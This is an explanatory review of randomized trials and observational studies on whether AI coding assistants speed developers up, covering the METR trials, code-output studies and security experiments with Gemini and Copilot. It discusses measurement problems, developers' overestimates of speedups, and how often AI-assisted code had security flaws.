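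Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied to Willison that some earlier trials found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than those in this trial, so inexperience doesn't explain the different result. He also warned against testing only heavy AI users, because they may have become worse at programming without AI, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is. But he agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn.

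A flat result over 50 hours could mean that there is little to learn, or that learning takes longer than that. The trial can't show which, because only two people went beyond 50 hours, and one was faster and the other slower.

The developers may also have been slower because they used AI more than they normally would, knowing that the study was about AI. Several said that they sometimes did. The researchers asked every developer whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The paper is not quite consistent about how the answers relate to the slowdown. According to a caption, the slowdown was greater among those who experimented or used AI as much as possible, but the text reports no clear effect. If overuse did contribute, the slowdown in ordinary work would be smaller.

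People who rely heavily on AI may also have stayed away, since taking part meant working without it on about half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study for that reason. Reluctance to work without AI became a serious problem when METR repeated the trial with newer tools.

Ruben Bloom, a participant who works on the code of the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work, which AI might have sped up more, because it was hard to describe as a neat task. His result may therefore understate how much AI helped with his work as a whole.

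Finally, developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the AI-disallowed tasks while fresh and the AI-allowed tasks while tired, the AI-allowed tasks would take longer even if AI made no difference. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not see everyone's full working day and don't rule it out.

The researchers judged several other explanations from smaller pieces of evidence:

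| Possible explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers took on more work when they had AI | Those who said they did were slowed down less | Unclear |
| The tasks were unusual | Developers called them normal but on the small side | Unclear |
| AI led to poor first versions that needed rework | Time after review differed little, and quality looked similar | Unclear |
| Waiting for the AI took too long | It took 4% of the time, and developers disagreed about whether it mattered | Unclear |
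| Developers didn't get the most out of the models | Better methods might have helped, but earlier trials found speedups without them | Unclear |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower | Unlikely |
| Developers left some tasks unfinished | Those who finished all of theirs were still 21% slower | Unlikely |

The researchers also consider it unlikely that rule-breaking, outdated models or the way they measured and analyzed time caused the slowdown. None of the objections shows that the measured slowdown was an error, though overuse and task order could have inflated it. The objections about experience, recruitment and withheld tasks mostly limit how widely the result applies.

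### Why a slowdown is hard to notice

The trial measured the perception gap but did not test any explanation for it. In Davison's article for IBM, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush says the cause of the gap is a question "that our work does not fully speak to".

Developers may have remembered their tasks with AI as shorter than they were, or remembered them correctly and overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Each developer gave a single number in the exit survey, which could result from either error.

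Developers also had little chance to correct their beliefs from experience. Each completed about 15 tasks on average, and the tasks varied widely in size. With a sixteenth of the trial's data, the standard error would be about four times as large. Even a developer who carefully analyzed their own logs could conclude only that AI's effect on task time was between a one-third reduction and more than a doubling. Bloom later got his individual result from the researchers, which ranged from 200% slower to 40% faster.

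So it isn't surprising that developers failed to detect a 19% slowdown. But their belief in a speedup still needs explaining, since they could have been unsure instead.

### Expectations that experience did not correct

The simplest explanation is that weeks of ambiguous experience barely changed the developers' minds, so their later estimate stayed close to their forecast. Similarly, in the 2022 Copilot trial, people who had only watched a video of the tool gave the same average estimate as people who had used it.

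Recent experiments outside programming found similar optimism. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. Some US adults predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o. On average, people were about right about how long working alone would take, but they underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute.

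One task was a logic puzzle. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes on it, but those who used AI took almost two minutes longer, partly because they had to make sense of its long-winded answers.

The same team ran three more experiments for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), with 2,691 participants in total. In one, people predicted that AI would cut the average task time from 99 seconds to 43. The measured times were 94 seconds without AI and 86 with it, so AI saved about 8 seconds instead of the predicted 56.

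The METR developers' forecasts were wrong in the same way. However, the tasks in these experiments took seconds or minutes, and the people making the predictions had not just done them. The results therefore help explain the developers' forecasts more than their later estimates.

Another of the experiments addresses more directly why experience didn't help. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. People who had started with AI chose it for 45% of the later tasks, compared with 28% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A few minutes with AI seems to have strengthened the belief that it saves time, although the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts for weeks.

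### Less effort, mistaken for less time

A developer who finishes a task less tired may conclude that it took less time. Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, favors a similar explanation. He says in Engineering Enablement's podcast interview *Unpacking METR's findings* that working with AI is so much fun that developers pay little attention to how long it takes. Talking through a bug with an AI is more pleasant than struggling with it alone.

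In the first set of experiments by Yu and colleagues, AI lowered people's ratings of their effort by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale but did not shorten the tasks overall. Time and effort were weakly correlated (0.26). The researchers suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, though they did not test this directly.

In the METR trial, one developer said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Developers also rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't compare those ratings between the two conditions. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues think a mistaken belief about speed is unlikely to be the only reason. Some developers may have been willing to take a little longer if the work was easier.

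*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) suggests that coding with AI may feel easier partly because developers think less about the work. It also cites interviews by Starr and Storey in which developers said that AI tools made work smoother at first but harder later, when they had to debug code they hadn't written.

Other studies of programmers suggest that effort is not the main explanation. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, development work was more mentally demanding with AI than without it, but felt about as productive. Developers felt more productive on the tasks where they thought AI had helped, even though these were no less demanding than the other tasks done with AI.

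*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software engineers twice, and both times 84% said that AI improved their productivity. Between the surveys, their ratings of its effect on mental load and on flow, the feeling of being absorbed in work, got worse. The correlation between flow and felt productivity fell from 0.49 to 0.20. Evidently, people can keep feeling more productive while the work becomes less pleasant. Reduced effort may add to the perception gap, but the gap probably doesn't depend on it.

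### Idle time and memorable successes

Developers may also not count the time they spend waiting for the AI. Bloom says that in his ordinary work he used to look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it had finished, though he says he was more disciplined during the trial. Another participant told the researchers that he spent such waits on Twitter. Anthony thinks even waits of 15 to 30 seconds add up.

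The developers do not seem to have left this time out of their logs. The recordings include idle time, and their length gives almost the same slowdown as the logged minutes. The developers could still have ignored the waiting in their overall estimate at the end. But a developer who remembered a 71-minute task as taking 48 minutes would have to forget roughly a third of it, and waiting for AI output took only 4% of the time. Even with some extra idling, uncounted waiting probably explains only a small part of the gap.

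Developers may have given more weight to striking successes than to small losses. A developer who remembers AI saving three hours on an unfamiliar task could easily forget several smaller losses on familiar ones. Anthony says that after an AI finishes a tedious job in ten seconds, developers try it on harder jobs. If it then fails for half an hour, they are tempted to keep going because they have already spent so much time on it. He recommends giving up after 10 to 15 minutes.

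This explanation is plausible, and it would account for developers' false belief in a speedup better than the idea that they forgot the time they spent waiting. But the evidence for it is anecdotal. Developers estimated the effect of AI only once, at the end. An estimate after each task would have shown whether they misjudged most tasks slightly or judged the rest by a few that went well.

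## August 2025 to 2026: the repeat trial and later measurements of speed

In August 2025, as agents spread among open-source developers, METR began a second, larger trial to see how AI's effect on speed was changing. It described the results in February 2026 but considers them unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers didn't want to work without AI.

### The second METR trial

Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI may help more. METR kept the design of the first trial but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

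| | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial is statistically significant. Weighting the two groups by the precision of their estimates gives a combined reduction in time of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less to 5% more.

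The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent). But the first trial's figure covers all 16 developers and the later one covers only the ten who returned, so some of the change may be due to which developers returned.

### Why METR calls the result unreliable

METR's main concern is that the developers who expected the most from AI did not take part. One developer from the first trial, who wanted to help but liked AI too much to give it up, replied "I'm torn" when invited back. METR thinks higher expectations of AI explain most of this reluctance and the lower pay explains some of it. Both changed between the two trials, so their effects are hard to separate.

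Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had done so. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four. With AI, all ten take

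6 × 95 + 4 × 40 = 730 minutes

instead of 1,000, a saving of 27%. Now suppose the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most. The remaining seven take 610 minutes with AI and 700 without, so the trial shows a saving of about 13%, less than half the true average. Adding more developers who choose tasks in the same way would make the 13% more precise but no closer to 27%.

The example assumes that developers know where AI helps, but they withhold the tasks on which they *expect* it to help. In the first trial, such forecasts were too optimistic but somewhat informative. The withheld tasks therefore probably benefit more than average, though less than developers think. METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the effect for these developers. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

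Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If developers mostly gave up on tasks that turned out harder than expected, the AI-disallowed tasks they finished took less time than a fair sample would have, which makes AI look less helpful than it was.

Agents also made the logged times less reliable. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent on one task, 40 minutes on a second task while the agent works, and 10 minutes checking the agent's work. The first task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Logging the full hour instead of the 20 minutes would triple the recorded time and make AI look slower. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but METR (2026) says in a progress report that many developers now use agents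 on several tasks at once.

Even perfect time logs would not show that some developers took on different types of task with agents.

### What the trial does and doesn't show

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. This is reasonable, though METR bases it partly on conversations with participants, and developers' impressions were badly wrong in the first trial.

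Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts claiming that the new trial found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% comes from ten of the 57 developers, its confidence interval includes zero, and METR doesn't trust it. It is also a reduction in time, equivalent to about 22% more work per hour. But Bowley exaggerates in writing that developers won't work without AI, since the 57 in the trial did so for part of their tasks.

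Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose note other METR staff partly dispute, writes that the speedup was large enough for developers' preferences to rule out a randomized trial. The refusals show that developers value AI, but not necessarily for its speed, since most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards despite the slowdown.

### Other designs and their costs

METR lists six ways to continue the research. Each one gives up something that the original trials had:

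| Design | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI and keep to the rules | Higher wages, and less evidence about long projects |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
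| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires combined with time-use studies | Researchers can reach many people | The answers rely on counterfactual estimates |
| Tests of agents working alone | No developers needed | The scores are hard to translate into time saved by people |

Higher pay is the most direct way to reduce refusals, but it is expensive. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, the average in the first trial, wages came to about $80,000 and would have been about $240,000 at the old rate. Higher pay might also bring back mostly developers who lose little by working without AI, since those who lose most would be the last to accept.

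METR surveyed technical workers in 2026. Other researchers have run trials with fixed tasks or studied records of ordinary work. Surveys are the easiest of these methods to run.

### Randomized trials with fixed tasks

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI helps developers who are learning something new. Working with Anthropic, they randomly assigned 52 people to do two programming tasks with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

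The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, according to Anthropic's summary (p = 0.39). These figures imply a confidence interval from roughly seven minutes less with AI to three minutes more, so the trial could easily have missed a useful speedup. Four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished it, so the time limit may have reduced the measured difference. On the quiz, the AI group scored 50% and the control group 67%, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.01).

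AI may have saved so little time because many participants didn't ask the assistant to write the code, although it could write correct code for both tasks. Some mostly asked for explanations, and some spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions. The four who left all the coding to the assistant finished in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison isn't randomized.

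In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those using AI were significantly faster (p = 0.03). Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and saw people in the control group losing time on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text. They added hints about these points for the main trial, which found no significant speedup. With so few people, the difference between the two results could be chance, but it suggests that a small change to the instructions can alter how much AI appears to help.

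The pilots also show how hard it has become to keep a control group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the control group used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second, and about 25% still used it. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings, and found no cheating. If they had not noticed the problem, any effect of AI would have looked smaller, because many people in both groups would have used it.

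The control group reported learning more than the AI group did, consistent with the control group's higher quiz scores. The AI group found the tasks easier but wasn't significantly faster.

A much larger trial avoids several of METR's problems. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India. They randomly assigned the employees to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to a weaker model, or with Copilot and a choice of weaker and stronger models. Each participant worked for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven tasks per block. The employees worked on an application whose code the firm had never published, so the code could not have been in the models' training data.

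Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and they learned whether they would have AI only when they logged in, so they couldn't decide whether to take part based on that. The firm had also removed their usual AI tools. The researchers score each block by the share of points the code earns on hidden tests. Because everyone has the same amount of time, a higher score means more correct work per hour, though it doesn't show how long any single task took.

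The design is still biased against AI because the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve at its first attempt, and AI would save the most time on those tasks. Another choice favors AI, because employees without coding skills always get AI and the researchers set their performance without it to zero instead of measuring it. The August 2026 registration contains no results.

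Researchers can also avoid refusals by giving everyone some form of AI. The RDEL newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI. Twenty experienced Copilot users did realistic tasks with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. Such a trial can show whether agents are better than older assistants, but not how either compares with working without AI.

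### Estimates from transcripts and code counts

Working without AI is becoming more costly, so a METR researcher tried to estimate time savings from records of people working with it. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

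The day was divided into ten-minute windows, and the time with AI was the total length of the windows in which the person typed at least one message. Messages to an agent at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would count as 20 minutes. This method handles parallel work well because each window counts only once, however many agents are running. But in this example it leaves out any time the person spent reading the agent's code between 9:10 and 9:30.

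One language model summarized each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to produce the successful parts. Its instructions were to ignore failed work and time spent setting up agents. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

These factors do not come from randomized comparisons, and METR describes them as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The researcher compared the model's time estimates with 34 estimates by staff members. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. The staff were also specialists who would often have worked faster than a typical experienced engineer.

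A more basic problem is that the time savings factor counts work people would have skipped without AI. One staff member judged that about three and a half of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without it. If someone spends an hour using AI to write a tool that nobody needed, and writing it by hand would have taken ten hours, the time savings factor is 10, but the person has lost an hour.

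The factor also covers only the work people do with Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours a day coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings does in eight hours what used to take 20, so they work 2.5 times as fast overall.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR suggests that its trials, in which developers were meant to do one task at a time, may therefore have understated what AI can do. But running more agents may also produce more work of little value.

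Several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the transcript method's. This is the opposite of the perception gap in the first METR trial, but it doesn't show that the staff underestimated AI's effect. The transcript method uses a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and that estimate may be wrong.

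In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer a speedup from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard economic model in which research output depends on code and on all other work:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* was a half and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5. The result depends heavily on *β*, which Kwa based on what people he asked found reasonable. If *β* was a quarter, the same increase in code would give 1.7 times as much research.

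The estimate also depends on how much a line of code is worth. Kwa calculates that developers in the first METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. He also warns that researchers may write code they barely need, or write it because coding has become fun. He still thinks a gain of more than two times is likely, but his calculation rests on a set of assumptions and is much weaker evidence than a trial.

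Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated how much effort went into each day's contributions by 41 people to one software repository. The share of days representing at least 12 hours of work rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says the increase suggests an effect of AI but is not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

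### More code, but few more releases

Researchers measure productivity in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures across studies of AI coding assistants, with a typical study using five. The choice of measure matters especially in studies of company and GitHub records, because AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

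Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records from 718 firms covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had just adopted an AI tool with changes at firms that adopted it later or never, rather than assigning AI at random. This comparison works if both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security and legal approval took, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

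After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Autocomplete and chat tools had smaller effects, and only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. To measure finished work, the researchers counted the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete in their planning software. Neither count rose significantly, and for agents the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become larger either.

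Chen and Stratton attribute the missing gain to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Suppose a team used to review 10 changes a week at 30 minutes each, or five hours. If agents raise the number to 12 and each review takes 36 minutes, the team needs 7.2 hours. It must take the extra 2.2 hours from other work or leave some changes unreviewed.

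Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The economists, from MIT and the Wharton School, estimated the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Output after adopting all three, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
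| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Supervised agents alone increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says he and his colleagues hear of developers doing in minutes what used to take a day. Such reports can be consistent with the 20% rise in releases if writing the code was only a small part of what it took to turn an idea into a release.

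This study isn't randomized either. People may start using an agent because they are about to begin a big project, so some of the extra work attributed to the agent may be due to the project. To reduce this problem, the economists matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the same year might be using AI without leaving a trace. They also applied the method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the estimates for agents don't just reflect busy periods.

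Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so people who wrote little code beforehand count as much as the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. (The paper gives 5% for this example, apparently by dividing the average increase by the combined total.) The results for releases exclude everyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample. Part of the drop between commits and releases may therefore be due to the two rows describing different people.

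Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

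[*θ* × *A*^−3 + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the earlier stage supplies 1% more. Take *θ* = 0.5 as an example. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Developers can do better than this by moving time from writing to reviewing, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

Kwa comes to nearly the opposite view about Anthropic. In his version of the model, an elasticity as low as 0.3 would mean that researchers write code 114 times as fast as before and spend 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. The two models divide the work differently, so their elasticities aren't directly comparable. Kwa also assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old. If much of it is unnecessary, useful code output has grown less than eightfold, and a low elasticity is more plausible.

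Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of that usefulness in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or users may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

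## 2026: security experiments with newer assistants

The early security experiments, which used Codex-era models, had conflicting results on whether AI made people's code less secure. Most of the experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In these, AI did not clearly make code less secure, but developers still often believed that insecure code was secure, whether or not they had used AI.

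### Gemini and a small web application

Jost and colleagues hired freelancers on Upwork to finish a small Python web application where users can register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one the paid version, Gemini Advanced. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and gave them two days and $60.

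In a pilot, one developer quit after learning that they would have to work without AI. The researchers therefore told participants in the main study only that it was about how developers work on a web application. Afterwards, 34 of 47 people in the group without AI said they would have liked AI help.

Two researchers read each program and gave it one point for each of five flaws it avoided. The table shows how many of the working programs had each flaw:

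| Flaw | What can go wrong | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Someone who steals the database can work out the passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Text typed by a user changes a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text saved by one user runs as code in another user's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | The application accepts data it should reject, such as a link that isn't a web address | 83% | 90% | 78% |
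| Cross-site request forgery | Another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command, such as deleting a link | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| **Average score (0 to 5)** | | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

Password storage improved most. It accounts for about 0.2 of the paid group's 0.45-point lead over the group without AI, and for most of the free group's smaller lead. The paper doesn't test each flaw separately, but 19 of 47 people without AI had the password storage flaw in their code, compared with 17 of 91 with either version of Gemini. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.008, which remains significant after correcting for five tests, one per flaw. The drop in SQL injection, from 10 of 47 to 10 of 91, could more easily be chance (p is about 0.1).

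Request forgery vulnerabilities and poor input validation were about as common with AI as without it. One reason may be that few developers were thinking about these problems. Nineteen participants said they had taken steps against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery. Ordinary tests don't reveal that an application lacks protection against forgery.

Gemini's help with the better-known flaws was uneven. One developer said its first answers stored passwords as plain text. Another replaced the `?` placeholders in Gemini's SQL with `%s`, then found that the original placeholders were correct.

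### Problems with the Gemini result

The odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI. The p-value was 0.025 before correcting for comparisons among three groups and 0.065 after. Jost and colleagues therefore report no significant difference.

The researchers dropped 30 of the 189 people who finished because they reported using the wrong tools. Seven people in the group without AI had used it anyway. In the Gemini groups, 14 people with the free version and 9 with the paid one had used a different AI tool or none. After also excluding programs that didn't work, the researchers scored 78% of the people who finished without AI, 61% of those with free Gemini and 81% of those with paid Gemini. These exclusions may have made the groups differ for reasons other than AI. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers formed the groups at random.

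The losses also left the researchers with only 138 programs to score, instead of the 159 they had planned for.

The researchers saw only the finished code and survey answers, so they could not check which tools people used. If some of the control group secretly used AI, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, the measured difference between the groups is too small.

The abstract also emphasizes that programming experience significantly improved security. One standard deviation more experience, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to the paper's text, but by 1.23 according to its table. The p-values for security experience differ as well (0.058 and 0.151), so the text probably describes an earlier analysis. Both estimates show a benefit, but a modest one, since the correlation between experience and score was only 0.2. Experienced developers may also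 differ from others in ways that the study didn't measure.

The text also gives the paid group's advantage as 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 6 to 15 points and a p-value of 0.06. The interval and the p-value can't both be right, because a 95% interval that excludes zero goes with a p-value below 0.05.

Gemini probably helped these freelancers store passwords more securely. It may or may not have improved their code's security overall, but the study gives no sign that it did harm.

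### Copilot and two security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied tasks in which security depends on using a library correctly. They hired 44 professional developers to do two tasks in Java, one with Copilot and one without AI. They randomly assigned each developer to one of four groups, which set the order of the tasks and determined which task the developer did with Copilot. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and told them their code would be judged on both whether it worked and whether it was secure.

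The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The second, harder task was to write a program that counts the unread messages in someone's Gmail account using OAuth, a system that lets a program access an account without being given the password.

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Encrypted connection** | | |
| Working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
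| Fully secure solutions | 0 | 0 |
| **Gmail program** | | |
| Working solutions | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions | 0 | 0 |

Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the harder task from 45% to 91% (p = 0.007 after adjusting for the developers' backgrounds).

On the first task, none of the 44 developers wrote code to check that the name in the server's certificate matched the server they wanted to reach. A server uses its certificate to prove its identity, so without this check, an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site can pose as the server. Two developers without Copilot and one with it also wrote code that accepted any certificate.

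All the Gmail programs lacked three protections that the researchers looked for. One was PKCE, which checks that the program collecting an access code is the one that asked for it.

"Fully secure" was a strict standard. On the first task, for example, the raters counted it as a flaw if the code didn't specify a version of the encryption protocol or specified an outdated one. Nineteen of the 22 solutions without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it had this flaw. Because no solution was fully secure, comparing the number of fully secure solutions can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed. The counts of individual flaws are more informative, and they were nearly the same in both conditions.

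Copilot could still have increased the total risk. Only a program that runs can expose anyone's email, and Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, all of which had security flaws.

### Who noticed the flaws

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Few recognized that their code was insecure:

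| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Encrypted connection** | | |
| Said their solution was insecure | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Said it was secure | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| **Gmail program** | | |
| Said their solution was insecure | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Said it was secure | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

(The others were neutral.)

Across both tasks, developers called their code insecure 8 times without Copilot and 3 times with it. One would expect this direction from the Stanford experiment, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these answers. On the Gmail task, more than half of the developers without Copilot had a program that didn't work, which may have given them another reason to doubt its security.

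Copilot showed no overall effect on how many people called their code secure. The number was lower with Copilot on the first task and higher on the second, and the total across both tasks was 31 of 44 in each condition. All of them were wrong by the researchers' standard, so overconfidence was as common without AI as with it.

The freelancers in the Gemini experiment also rated the security of their own work on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The groups' actual security scores rose in the same order, so these ratings are no evidence that AI made people overconfident. But even the paid group's programs had nearly three of the five flaws on average, so ratings above 5 seem too high.

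### Asking for security

Although Mousavi and colleagues had announced that they would judge security, only seven developers mentioned it to Copilot, and five of those just copied a sentence from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, but Copilot fixed this when the developer asked it to double-check the security. The other developer asked Copilot to review the security of a working Gmail program, received several recommendations and finished the task without following them.

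The researchers then tested what would have happened if more people had asked for a review. They reopened 38 of the developers' conversations with Copilot and added one more prompt: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

On the encrypted connection, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or missing protocol version and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases and recommended it in 45% of the rest, leaving about a third with neither a fix nor a recommendation. The review was much less effective on the Gmail programs. Copilot advised developers to protect stored passwords and access tokens but gave inadequate suggestions for doing so, and it never mentioned the three missing protections.

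A review prompt helped most with the simpler task. A clean-looking review of the Gmail program could have made a developer more confident without making the program safer, but the researchers ran these prompts themselves and didn't ask developers what they thought of the answers.

Another experiment tested the effect of asking the developer, instead of the assistant, for secure code. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 80 freelancers into four groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for writing the part of a Java application that registers new users.

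A secure application adds a random value called a salt to each password, runs the result through a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and stores the output instead of the password. The salt makes identical passwords produce different outputs. The researchers scored the security of each solution's password storage from 0 to 7. They let anyone whose solution stored passwords in plain text try again, this time with a request to store them securely.

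| Instruction | Average score, first submission | Average score, final submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Of the 40 people who did not receive the security instruction, 32 at first stored passwords as plain text, compared with 9 of the 40 who did. Many of these developers evidently knew how to protect passwords, or could find out quickly, but didn't do so until someone asked.

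People instructed to use AI had lower average scores than the matching groups without that instruction, and on the final submissions the difference is larger than chance would usually produce (a rank test on the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.03). But the assistants probably didn't cause the difference. The instruction raised the share of people using AI only from 45% to 70%, and in the group given only that instruction, the lowest scores came mostly from people who ignored it. The five who didn't use AI averaged 1.2 on their final submissions, compared with 4.1 among those who did.

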